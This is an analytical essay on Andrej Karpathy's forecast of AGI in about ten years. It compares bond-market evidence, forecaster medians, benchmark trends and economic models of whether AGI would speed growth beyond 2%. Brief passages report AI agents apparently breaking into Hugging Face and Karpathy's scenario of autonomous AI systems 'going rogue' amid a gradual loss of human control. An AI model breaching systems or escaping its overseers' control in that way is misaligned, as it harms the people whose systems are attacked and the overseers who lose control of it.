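If faster AI means faster growth, this is the opposite of what the argument about saving would lead us to expect. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would mean that investors cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe because it is most of a normal year's growth. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI's gains might go to rich households,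 who save a lot and buy bonds, or good AI news might make US government debt look safer.

Four days after Karpathy's interview, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) published *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, which presented bond prices as the judgement of people with "skin in the game". They concluded that investors took AI's economic potential seriously but were "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth" (quoted from a reprint).

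Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) casts doubt on that conclusion. He repeated their analysis of an earlier set of releases and found the same fall. But for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release. When he combined the two kinds, the total effect was much smaller and hard to tell from zero. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely, but a result that depends so much on which releases are included is weak support for any particular story about growth.

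On the Monday after Karpathy's interview, the ten-year yield fell from 4.02% to 3.98%, according to the Associated Press. A small fall would fit Chow and colleagues' theory if investors had decided that AGI was further away, but it would fit the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found if they had decided it was closer. A move this small is also normal for a Monday. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 dates because other news swamps the effect on any single one.

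AI shares could also be expensive because workers buy them as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wondered whether AI would take his whole job within six years, and reasoned that technology shares would probably do well if it did. Buying them would partly insure him against losing his salary. People who think like this will pay more for AI shares than the expected profits justify, just as they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. The shares' prices would then look like a bubble to anyone who counted only the profits. A worker who believed Karpathy would need less of this insurance for the next few years and might sell some of the shares.

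## Whether ten years is a short timeline

Forecasters name a specific year, whereas the year investors have in mind has to be guessed from bond yields. Karpathy's ten years end in October 2035, and several groups have published median dates for AGI or something close to it, so you can see who expects it sooner than he does. The order of the dates is harder to interpret, because the forecasters had different systems in mind.

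### 2035 among the forecasts

Anyone can make a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus and change it later. For its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), users spread their probability over future dates, and the site combines their answers. By August 2025, 1,741 people had taken part. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The panel's latest forecast dates are in the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

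The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its dates every quarter. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the project's forecast for an "automated coder" with the institute's forecast for AGI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives his own date and another of Kokotajlo's.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that can do an AI company's programming in place of its staff | April 2026 | 2028 |
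| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2026 | 2030 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes four tests, including robotics | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | Same | August 2025 | July 2032 |
| Metaculus | Same | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | Same | November 2025 | June 2033 |
| Karpathy | An agent you would prefer to hire for an arbitrary job | October 2025 | About 2035 |
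| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2026 | 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Same | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
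| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Karpathy's date is later than both of Kokotajlo's and all four from Metaculus, and 7 to 15 years earlier than those of the researchers and the expert panel. Patel, who asked him in an interview why it should take ten years, also expected an earlier date. Ord reports Patel's median as 2032, about three years before Karpathy's date, for AI that learns on the job as quickly as a person in any white-collar work.

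The forecasts behind these medians cover a wide range of dates. In August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Karpathy's date of October 2035 is about a third of the way from the median to the later end, or roughly the 60th percentile. According to Ord, Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, gives AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, which runs from January 2033 to January 2037. That puts Karpathy's date at about Kokotajlo's 70th percentile, with more than a one-in-four chance that a decade is too short.

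### Different machines

Metaculus users answering the AGI question are forecasting when a single system will pass a set of tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, reproduces some of the rules. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, pictures and sound to try to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic ability and high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. A system could pass all of these tests and still be a poor employee, or be an excellent accountant and fail for years because of the robotics requirement.

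Manifold's date for the same event is 2036, later than any Metaculus median in the table. Some of the gap may arise because Manifold shows an expected date, which is an average. A few people who think AGI is very distant can move an average by many years without changing the median. For example, forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2070 have a median of 2031 but an average of 2043.

The automated coder is an easier target than Karpathy's worker because it only has to do one job. It could arrive in 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, while companies still have to check everything their bookkeeping agents do. Kokotajlo's 2030 date is for something harder than an intern, yet it is five years earlier than Karpathy's, so different definitions don't explain that disagreement.

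The expert panel's forecast is harder to compare with Karpathy's. The AI it describes has to beat a professional in the top tenth, far more than anyone asks of an intern. But that AI may fail at a tenth of the tasks, doesn't have to do physical work, and may cost five times as much as a person. If Karpathy meant an intern, much of the 15-year gap between him and the experts could be the difference between an intern and a top professional. If he meant any job, including physical ones like plumbing, then he expects something broader than they do, 15 years sooner.

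The panel's dates also assume that AGI exists before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that it does. For someone who accepts that 80%, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens some time after 2050, so the table makes the experts look a little more optimistic than they are.

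The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than any of the differences above. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that in 2023 AI Impacts also asked when AI would outperform people at all occupations, and the median answer was 2116. For all tasks, it was 2047. The two answers are 69 years apart, though it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task better. The whole table, from Kokotajlo's coder to the expert panel, covers only 22 years.

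Comparisons are therefore safest when the person with the earlier date also set the harder test. Kokotajlo is clearly more bullish than Karpathy. Karpathy is more bullish than the expert panel if he meant any job, but perhaps only slightly if he meant an intern. He and the Metaculus users could easily agree about everything except robotics.

### Metaculus before and after the interview

Between August and November 2025, the Metaculus median moved from July 2032 to June 2033. Karpathy gave his interview during that period, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced the forecasters.

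In February 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2030. It moved 27 months later in the six months to August, before Karpathy appeared on Patel's podcast, and another 11 months later in the next three, a slightly slower pace. The median also fluctuates. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives it as 2033 in July 2025, so it had already reached that year and returned to 2032 before moving to 2033 again. About 240 more people had joined by August than by February, and newcomers can shift a median even if nobody else changes their forecast.

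*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a Metaculus question about an easier target. The median forecast moved from 27 September 2027 to 17 October 2027 over five days at the end of October 2025, a small change given that users disagree by years.

ishankhire writes in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* that the interview led to "slightly longer timelines", because Karpathy was convincing about the need for new algorithms. If enough Metaculus users reacted the same way, Karpathy moved the median forecast there, but probably by less than it moves in an ordinary month.

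The delay didn't last. By October 2026 the median was back to November 2030, seven months later than it had been in February 2025.

### A decade as the "anti hype" position

People who worry about the dangers of AI were baffled that anyone found Karpathy's forecast reassuring. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought it strange that the "anti hype" position was now that AGI was a decade away. In a comment that thezvi reprints, he called the situation very alarming and said it wasn't obvious that ten years would be enough time to prepare.

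Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, said he was "desperate" for people to accept both that current AI is slop with dishonest marketing and that staggering change, possibly including human extinction, is 5 to 20 years away and needs a policy response now. He complained that the debate was now between people who expect AI to take all the jobs in two years and people who call them idiots because it will take 10 to 20.

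thezvi agrees with Wildeford's second point but only partly with his first, because some AI output is already extremely useful. He thinks the two-year position is obviously wrong. The 10-to-20-year position could be right, he says, but its supporters talk as though automating every job were a minor event. He notices the same habit in Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who says that AGI is far away and, when pressed, means something like ten years.

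According to thezvi, Karpathy was only arguing with people who expected AGI even sooner, which was "totally fair play". Karpathy told Patel that he wanted forecasts to be calibrated, partly because governments might make mistakes by acting on the very fast ones. Thezvi adds that a few extra years give people time to prepare, but they may not use it.

Helen Toner had made the historical version of this complaint six months before the interview. Her essay on timelines, published in her newsletter *Rising Tide* on 1 April (Toner, 2025), has a subtitle saying that human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". In the opening, reposted as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she writes that people with short timelines used to want to start preparing, while people with long timelines said that advanced AI was too remote to bother with and that everyone should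 concentrate on problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. She thought this was a perfectly sensible debate.

When people with long timelines expect AGI in 2035, it no longer makes sense to say that AGI is too far off to plan for. Someone who believes that date can still think bias and surveillance matter more.

Whether ten years is short depends on how long preparation takes, not on whether Karpathy's forecast is right. Miles says only that ten years might not be enough. He and Wildeford were already worried about AI before the interview, so they had reason to take "ten years" as a warning.

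### The case that 2035 is much too early

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at "much less than 1 in 10,000".

The usual case for a very low probability starts with how researchers measure AI. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and most work isn't like that. No program can mark a difficult conversation with a client or a decision about which product to drop, so a model can get nearly full marks on every benchmark and still be bad at most jobs. Jobs also keep producing situations that nobody has written about, and people often learn from one example what a model needs thousands to learn. If nobody knows how to fix that, more computing power may only raise benchmark scores.

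These are good reasons to doubt any forecast based on benchmarks alone, and Karpathy shares some of them, but they don't justify a probability of 1 in 10,000. For that, you would have to be almost certain that nobody would find a way around the problem in ten years, even with hundreds of billions of dollars going into the search. The commenter also says that most AI experts disagree with the forum's majority view. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers surveyed gave a 25% chance of AI that could do every task by the early 2030s, 2,500 times the commenter's limit.

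Gary Marcus makes a more moderate claim in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), writing that AGI won't arrive this decade and isn't close. He was responding to Hassabis, who in the spring had put AGI at about 2030. At Davos in January, Hassabis had described a much higher standard: a system that could come up with a theory like Einstein's, invent a new kind of art as Picasso did, and control a body as well as an athlete. He thought that was 5 to 10 years away.

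Marcus said he was "100%" with the January version. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, which includes Karpathy's date of 2035. Marcus may have been agreeing with the definition more than the dates, but if he meant both, one of the best-known critics of language models does not object to 2035.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk by a Princeton researcher who tests AI agents, questions the point of forecasting a date. The speaker takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could start improving themselves, but argues that even then no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Anyone who agrees with him can treat 2035 as one year in a long process and has no reason to call it early or late.

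### Karpathy after October 2025

Karpathy's switch to coding agents unsettled him. On 26 December 2025, ten weeks after the interview, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to 凤凰网, he compared the change in his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake and the new agent tools to an alien machine without a manual. He thought anyone who mastered them might become ten times as productive.

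By March 2026 he hardly wrote code by hand. He said on the podcast No Priors that as a doctoral student he had worried about his graphics chips sitting idle, and that he now worried about not keeping enough agents busy.

In October 2026 he went further, writing in a post reported by Business Today that advanced AI could finish in weeks what had taken very experienced professionals years. He worried that people might not keep up, because thousands of agents working on one project produce more than anyone can read. Months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, people were still piecing together how it had happened. He expected mathematicians to spend a long time on the 722 manuscripts OpenAI had just released.

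In the same post he said that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a small group were feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". Business Today reports no new date for AGI, and his description is consistent with several. An AI that does years of expert mathematics in weeks is far beyond an intern in that subject. But an agent you would hire for any job would give most professionals much more than a modest uplift, or replace them, and by his own account that hadn't happened.

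His evidence has changed as well as his opinion. In October 2025 he worked outside the big laboratories and was judging products that anyone could buy. A year later he worked at Anthropic, where he could see systems the public couldn't. He knew more, but his employer benefits when people are excited about AI, and listeners had trusted him before partly because he had no such employer.

### Does the decade now look too slow?

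Rob Wiblin, who called Karpathy's change a complete reversal, and Todd (2026) both think people underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, the public, AI executives and himself against 18 months of results. Todd has written about AGI timelines for years and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025.

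| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months. Nobody knows whether the same delay applies to AGI. If it does, Amodei's January 2025 forecast of 2026 or 2027, one to three years away, could slip to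 as late as 2034.

This is a reason to give less weight to the latest dates in the first table, because the superforecasters who put AGI at 2047 also predicted the slowest progress on questions that already have answers. It is a weaker reason to think that 2035 is too late, because Todd was scoring forecasts of benchmarks and sales, which forecasters can count, while Karpathy's doubts were about learning on the job and reliability. Todd was also judging a debate he had taken part in, having argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he marked himself down too.

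Todd and the AI Futures Project both rely partly on METR's time horizons. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May, its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

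This helps explain why they expect an automated coder so soon. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, so getting there from 16 hours takes seven doublings, or 28 to 32 months at their pace. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the horizon would reach a working year in the second half of 2028.

The calculation has several weaknesses. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend is moving beyond the range it can measure. The January figure for Opus 4.5 came before a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The calculation also relies on a 50% success rate on two-day tasks, which would be too low for an employee. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are much shorter. Todd says their length reached three hours in April 2026, though that was eight months earlier than most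 forecasters expected.

Anyone who still expects agents to take until 2035 has to think either that the doubling will slow down or that a model could finish a year-long programming task half the time and still be far from employable. The second is quite believable. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ord, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job, and thinks it could need six months to 20 years to reach the level of a senior employee, depending on the work. If Kokotajlo is right that AI will match top experts in 2030, and AI then needs another five years to learn the average job, Karpathy's ten-year forecast is also right.

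Demis Hassabis has shortened his timeline faster than the forecasting sites have. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he said AGI was 5 to 10 years away, and that he put it at about 2030 in May 2026 and at 2028 or 2029 in October. Yet in April he had listed continuous learning, memory and dependable reasoning as still missing, which is close to the list Karpathy gave Patel. The two agree about the gaps but differ by six or seven years on how long it will take to fill them. Hassabis also admitted that he sometimes speaks urgently to make governments pay attention, so his dates are partly advocacy.

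### Bold and accurate

How bold Karpathy's forecast was depends on what informed people believed in October 2025, which later events can't change. It was a little cautious compared with Metaculus and quite daring compared with the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, whose latest median was seven years later. Its accuracy depends on events that mostly haven't happened yet.

A cautious forecast can be as wrong as a bold one, though people often treat it as safer. Todd's best example is mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a great unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that it would happen much sooner, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. Mathematicians may need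 years to confirm it, but if it holds up, Schmidt was right and the median researcher's date was about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Karpathy's forecast is hard to score because it has no agreed test. Lee raises this problem about the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Benaich scores his own predictions each autumn, and of the ten he made in 2025 he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He will have to decide what AGI means before he can score this one.

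With a loose enough definition of AGI, Karpathy's ten-year forecast was nine and a half years too long. In TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen says that models released in the first half of 2026 were "as smart as a person" and that AGI had therefore arrived. He based this on their answers to his questions. Karpathy's own test is whether employers prefer the agent for jobs of every kind, and nobody has claimed that they do.

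Even a clear result would be weaker evidence about Karpathy's judgement than people will probably assume. If he meant 2035 as his 50% date, he considered an earlier arrival as likely as a later one, so an employable agent in either 2031 or 2040 wouldn't show that he had reasoned badly. Judging his skill as a forecaster would require dozens of his predictions, with dates and tests attached. Ord suspects the public will be less patient, because most people feel entitled to complain once a named year arrives.

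## Whether ten years to AGI at 2% growth counts as transformative

One reason to call Karpathy's forecast aggressive is that AGI would change so much else. The argument goes like this:

1. AGI can do any economically valuable task at human level or better.
2. A machine that can do that would transform the economy.
3. Karpathy expects AGI in about ten years.
4. So Karpathy expects a transformed economy in about ten years.

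Step 1 is the definition he has always used, and he accepted step 3 in his follow-up post. But he told Patel that AGI would leave the economy growing at about 2% a year, as the internet had. If "transform" means "speed up growth", he rejects step 2, and step 4 doesn't follow from his views.

### Two tests for "transformative"

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave two definitions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first defines transformative AI by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

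AI can meet the second, more detailed definition in any of three ways. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people. It could do everything human scientists do to develop a revolutionary technology. Or it could take the form of surveillance or weapons that drive such a revolution themselves. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the second definition would quite likely meet the first, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. Karpathy expects AI that would meet the second but not the first, because he expects the capability without the jump in growth.

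Full AGI easily passes the capability test, since a machine that can do any job can do most jobs. It could fail Karnofsky's test only on cost. Karpathy's definition doesn't mention cost, so an AI accountant ten times as expensive as a human one could count as AGI for him and still fail. AGI that only does desk work is harder to classify. Karpathy's guess that such work makes up 10–20% of the economy is far short of half the world's wages, while thezvi's 75% would be more than enough. Both had rich countries in mind, and farmers make up a larger share of workers worldwide.

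In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across the test by effect imagined something much smaller than it requires. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers. A technology as important as electricity could therefore fail the test. He added that the effect doesn't need to have happened by the forecast date, as long as it is more or less locked in by then.

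### Why Karpathy expects 2%

Karpathy told Patel that he had looked in the GDP figures for AI, and then for computers and mobile phones, which he considered very transformative, and couldn't find any of them. He said new technologies spread so slowly that their effects average out into the same exponential GDP curve. The first iPhone, for example, didn't have an App Store.

He applied the same reasoning to AI research. Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Karpathy said yes, but added that one had already been going on for decades. Engineers had used compilers, search engines and autocomplete to build better tools, and he saw Claude Code as a continuation of this.

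The long-run record supports him. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows average income per person in America growing 2.0% a year since the late nineteenth century. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes his example that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

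Jones also suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, AI could matter enormously even if growth stays at 2%. Suppose growth would have dropped to 1% without AI. After 30 years, people would be about a third richer than they would have been without it, though growth would have stayed on its past trend. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and also describes a scenario in which AI speeds up growth a lot.

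Karpathy overstates how smooth the record is. According to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. Timothy B. Lee notes in Understanding AI that productivity boomed between 1997 and 2004, around the time many companies finished fitting computers into their work. He admits it is hard to say how much of the boom came from computers, but Karpathy's claim that "you can't find them" is too strong.

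GDP is also a poor way to detect the spread of a technology that keeps getting cheaper, because it adds up what people pay. Computers are now everywhere, but in Jones's chart their share of the economy's income has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985, because falling prices offset their spread.

### Patel's reply

Patel answered that true AGI differs from earlier inventions because it is labour itself. He compared it to 10 billion extra people, all able to invent things and start companies. Nobody has to plan how clever, experienced immigrants will fit into the economy, he said, because they work that out for themselves. Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, and had already taken over many jobs that consisted of processing information.

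Patel then argued that growth rates have changed before. He put growth at about 0.2% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 2% after it, and thought AI might raise it to 20%. He also mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had grown by more than 10% a year for decades.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.02 times larger | 347 years |
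| 2% | 1.22 times | 35 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 3.8 years |

If a household's $80,000 income grew as fast as the economy, it would reach about $97,500 after ten years of 2% growth, or about $495,000 after ten years of 20% growth. Going from 2% to 20% would multiply the growth rate by ten, as the Industrial Revolution did by Patel's figures. He therefore expects AI whose effects would pass Karnofsky's test.

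Karpathy was suspicious of the statistics from before the Industrial Revolution, but his main objection was that Patel was assuming a sudden jump, as though a "God in a box" would arrive one day and solve everything. Patel said he wasn't. He argued that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 wouldn't have found one key invention, yet growth became ten times as fast. This is a good answer, because growth can speed up through many small steps. Karpathy said only that it was hard to tell and that he didn't intuitively feel it. He had already told Patel that he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another", so he seems to hold the 2% part of his forecast loosely.

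Patel's example of Shenzhen is weaker. ishankhire, who thinks Karpathy is wrong about growth after AGI, notes that fast-growing cities were often catching up. They could adopt machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, whereas a rich country has to invent new ones. Shenzhen shows that a city can build and hire fast enough to grow by 10% a year, but not that anyone can invent new machines and methods that quickly.

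The 10 billion extra people would also need computers to run on, and ishankhire points out that every copy of an AI costs money to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines this problem for AI research. In its model, a more capable AI raises the limit on what automated researchers can achieve, but only greater efficiency, meaning more work from the same chips, increases their number. Efficiency has the same role as population growth in ordinary models of economic growth. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers is fixed and growth can't stay exponential.

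### Weak links

Economists who expect AI to have a modest effect on growth mostly rely on the idea of weak links. If a job needs several different tasks, being extremely fast at one of them soon stops helping. Suppose a company's output of new medicines depends on research, R, and clinical trials, T, and that

output = 1 / (1/R + 1/T)

If R and T are both 2, output is 1. If AI makes research ten times as productive, R is 20 and output rises to only about 1.8. Even with infinite research, output could reach only 2, because the company still has to run the trials.

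Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a whole economy this way, with tasks that are even harder to substitute for one another. Their model also contains the feedback that Patel had in mind, since automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They run it under two assumptions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
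- If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could do that, so the model stops being useful at some point before then.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they describe as "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups differ largely because economists take weak links so seriously. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, puts Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040, a figure apparently taken from another version of their paper. Bayesian Investor finds even that too slow and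 expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

Other published scenarios are just as far apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, from an extra 0.12 percentage points of annual growth to total annual growth of 18% or 30%. Over ten years, an economy grows to 1.24 times its original size at 2.19% a year and to almost 14 times at 30%.

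Even a modest effect could lift growth above 2%, though. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, quoted by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. If companies took ten years to make the change, growth would average about 3.8% over that decade before falling back to 2%. If they took 50 years, it would average about 2.4%, which would be easy to miss. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish this temporary boost from a lasting one, which they expect from technologies that the whole economy builds on and from those that improve invention itself. Karpathy includes invention among the things AI will automate, so on their account he should expect a lasting boost.

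The weak-link argument best supports Karpathy if his AGI does only desk work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential tasks are physical. If machines cannot do one of those tasks at any finite cost, people keep working no matter how much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a weak link in office work too, because even if AI does 99% of the work, people may still have to check that it did what they wanted.

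But the argument gets much weaker for AGI as Karpathy originally defined it. A machine that can do any economically valuable task at human level can also run the clinical trials and do the checking. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines do every task, and the slow scenario is slow because people remain essential for decades. Karpathy can't assume both that AGI can do everything and that weak links will hold back growth long after it arrives, unless AGI is very expensive or people refuse to let it do some jobs.

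### A foreign world with ordinary growth

Karpathy told Patel that the exponential would get "extremely vertical" and that living in such a world would feel very foreign. He thought the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of understanding and control, as people added AI systems everywhere until hardly anyone understood how it all worked. He imagined many competing systems becoming more autonomous, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Society as a whole might lose control of the results even if individuals still controlled their own AIs.

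Patel objected that understanding and control are different, since a US president has a lot of power but may understand little of what the government does. Karpathy agreed but still expected people to lose both.

thezvi couldn't make the two halves fit. "Don't you have to pick a side?" he asked, since Karpathy seemed to believe in an accelerating intelligence explosion and in growth that stays at 2% "like it's some law of nature". He added that a single invention could break the trend. If a superintelligence did nothing except design a cheap fusion power plant that people could build in a reasonable time, that alone would be enough.

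This charge is partly wrong, because GDP doesn't measure who is in control. An economy can grow by 2% a year while its banks, courts and power stations come to depend on systems that nobody understands. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes a more extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. His main expectation was ordinary growth of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. Jones gives an economic reason why danger could arrive before prosperity. Weak links hold back the benefits of AI, but someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link, for example by using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

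"Extremely vertical" is harder to defend. Any steady exponential eventually looks steep. At 2% a year, an income of $80,000 grows by $1,600 in the first year and by more than $11,000 in the hundredth. But people living through the decade after AGI would notice nothing unusual in their pay. If Karpathy meant that life would become foreign well within a lifetime, either the change would have to come from something GDP misses, or he was wrong about the 2%.

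### Slow diffusion and "normal technology"

Karpathy's best defence against thezvi is that new technology spreads slowly. In Understanding AI, Lee illustrates this with the way owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors. The example comes from a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David.

David was trying to explain why computers hadn't yet made American companies more productive. Productivity boomed from 1997 to 2004, after he wrote, which seems to support his theory. But the theory predicts a delay followed by faster growth, while Karpathy expects no faster growth. The comparison with electric motors is also imperfect, because an AI that can do any job could help reorganise the company, while a motor couldn't redesign the factory. Human owners, customers and regulators would still slow the reorganisation down.

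Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make slow change part of a broader view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal," and argue against treating AI as something like a separate species. In slides of the same title, Narayanan predicts that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same," and says the transformative effects will unfold over decades.

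Karpathy sounds like Narayanan when he calls AI an extension of computing, but he is much more pessimistic about control. Narayanan wrote in his slides that there is work to do on preparing for catastrophic risks "but we're on track". Karpathy thought losing control was the most likely outcome and offered Patel no way to prevent it.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The same objection applies to Karpathy. Slow adoption tells you how long companies will take to install a machine, and nothing about what happens when it can replace any worker. thezvi likewise argues that a few extra years of diffusion end up in the same place.

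### Which sense the forecast meets

| Sense of "transformative" | Does Karpathy's forecast meet it? |
|---|---|
| As important as electricity or the internet | Yes |
| AI able to do most jobs, or work worth over half of all wages, at about the cost of people | Yes for full AGI, if it is cheap enough; not for desk work alone, on his own figures |
| Growth speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution | No |
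| A change in human control as large as that revolution | Possibly, but he gave no date |

People who use "transformative" to describe an AI's capability should find Karpathy's forecast very bold. In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and this was important to his decision to make AI a priority. Karpathy's decade ends seven months before that 20-year period does. If ten years is Karpathy's 50% date, his probability is about five times Karnofsky's minimum.

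People who take "transformative" to mean faster growth should find the forecast conservative, whatever date it gives for AGI. They may also have to wait a long time to learn whether it is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, three futures look almost identical for the next 75 years, although growth explodes in one and eventually falls to a low rate in another. Growth of 20% starting in 2035 would be obvious within a few years, but a rise from 2% to 2.5% could take decades to distinguish from good luck.
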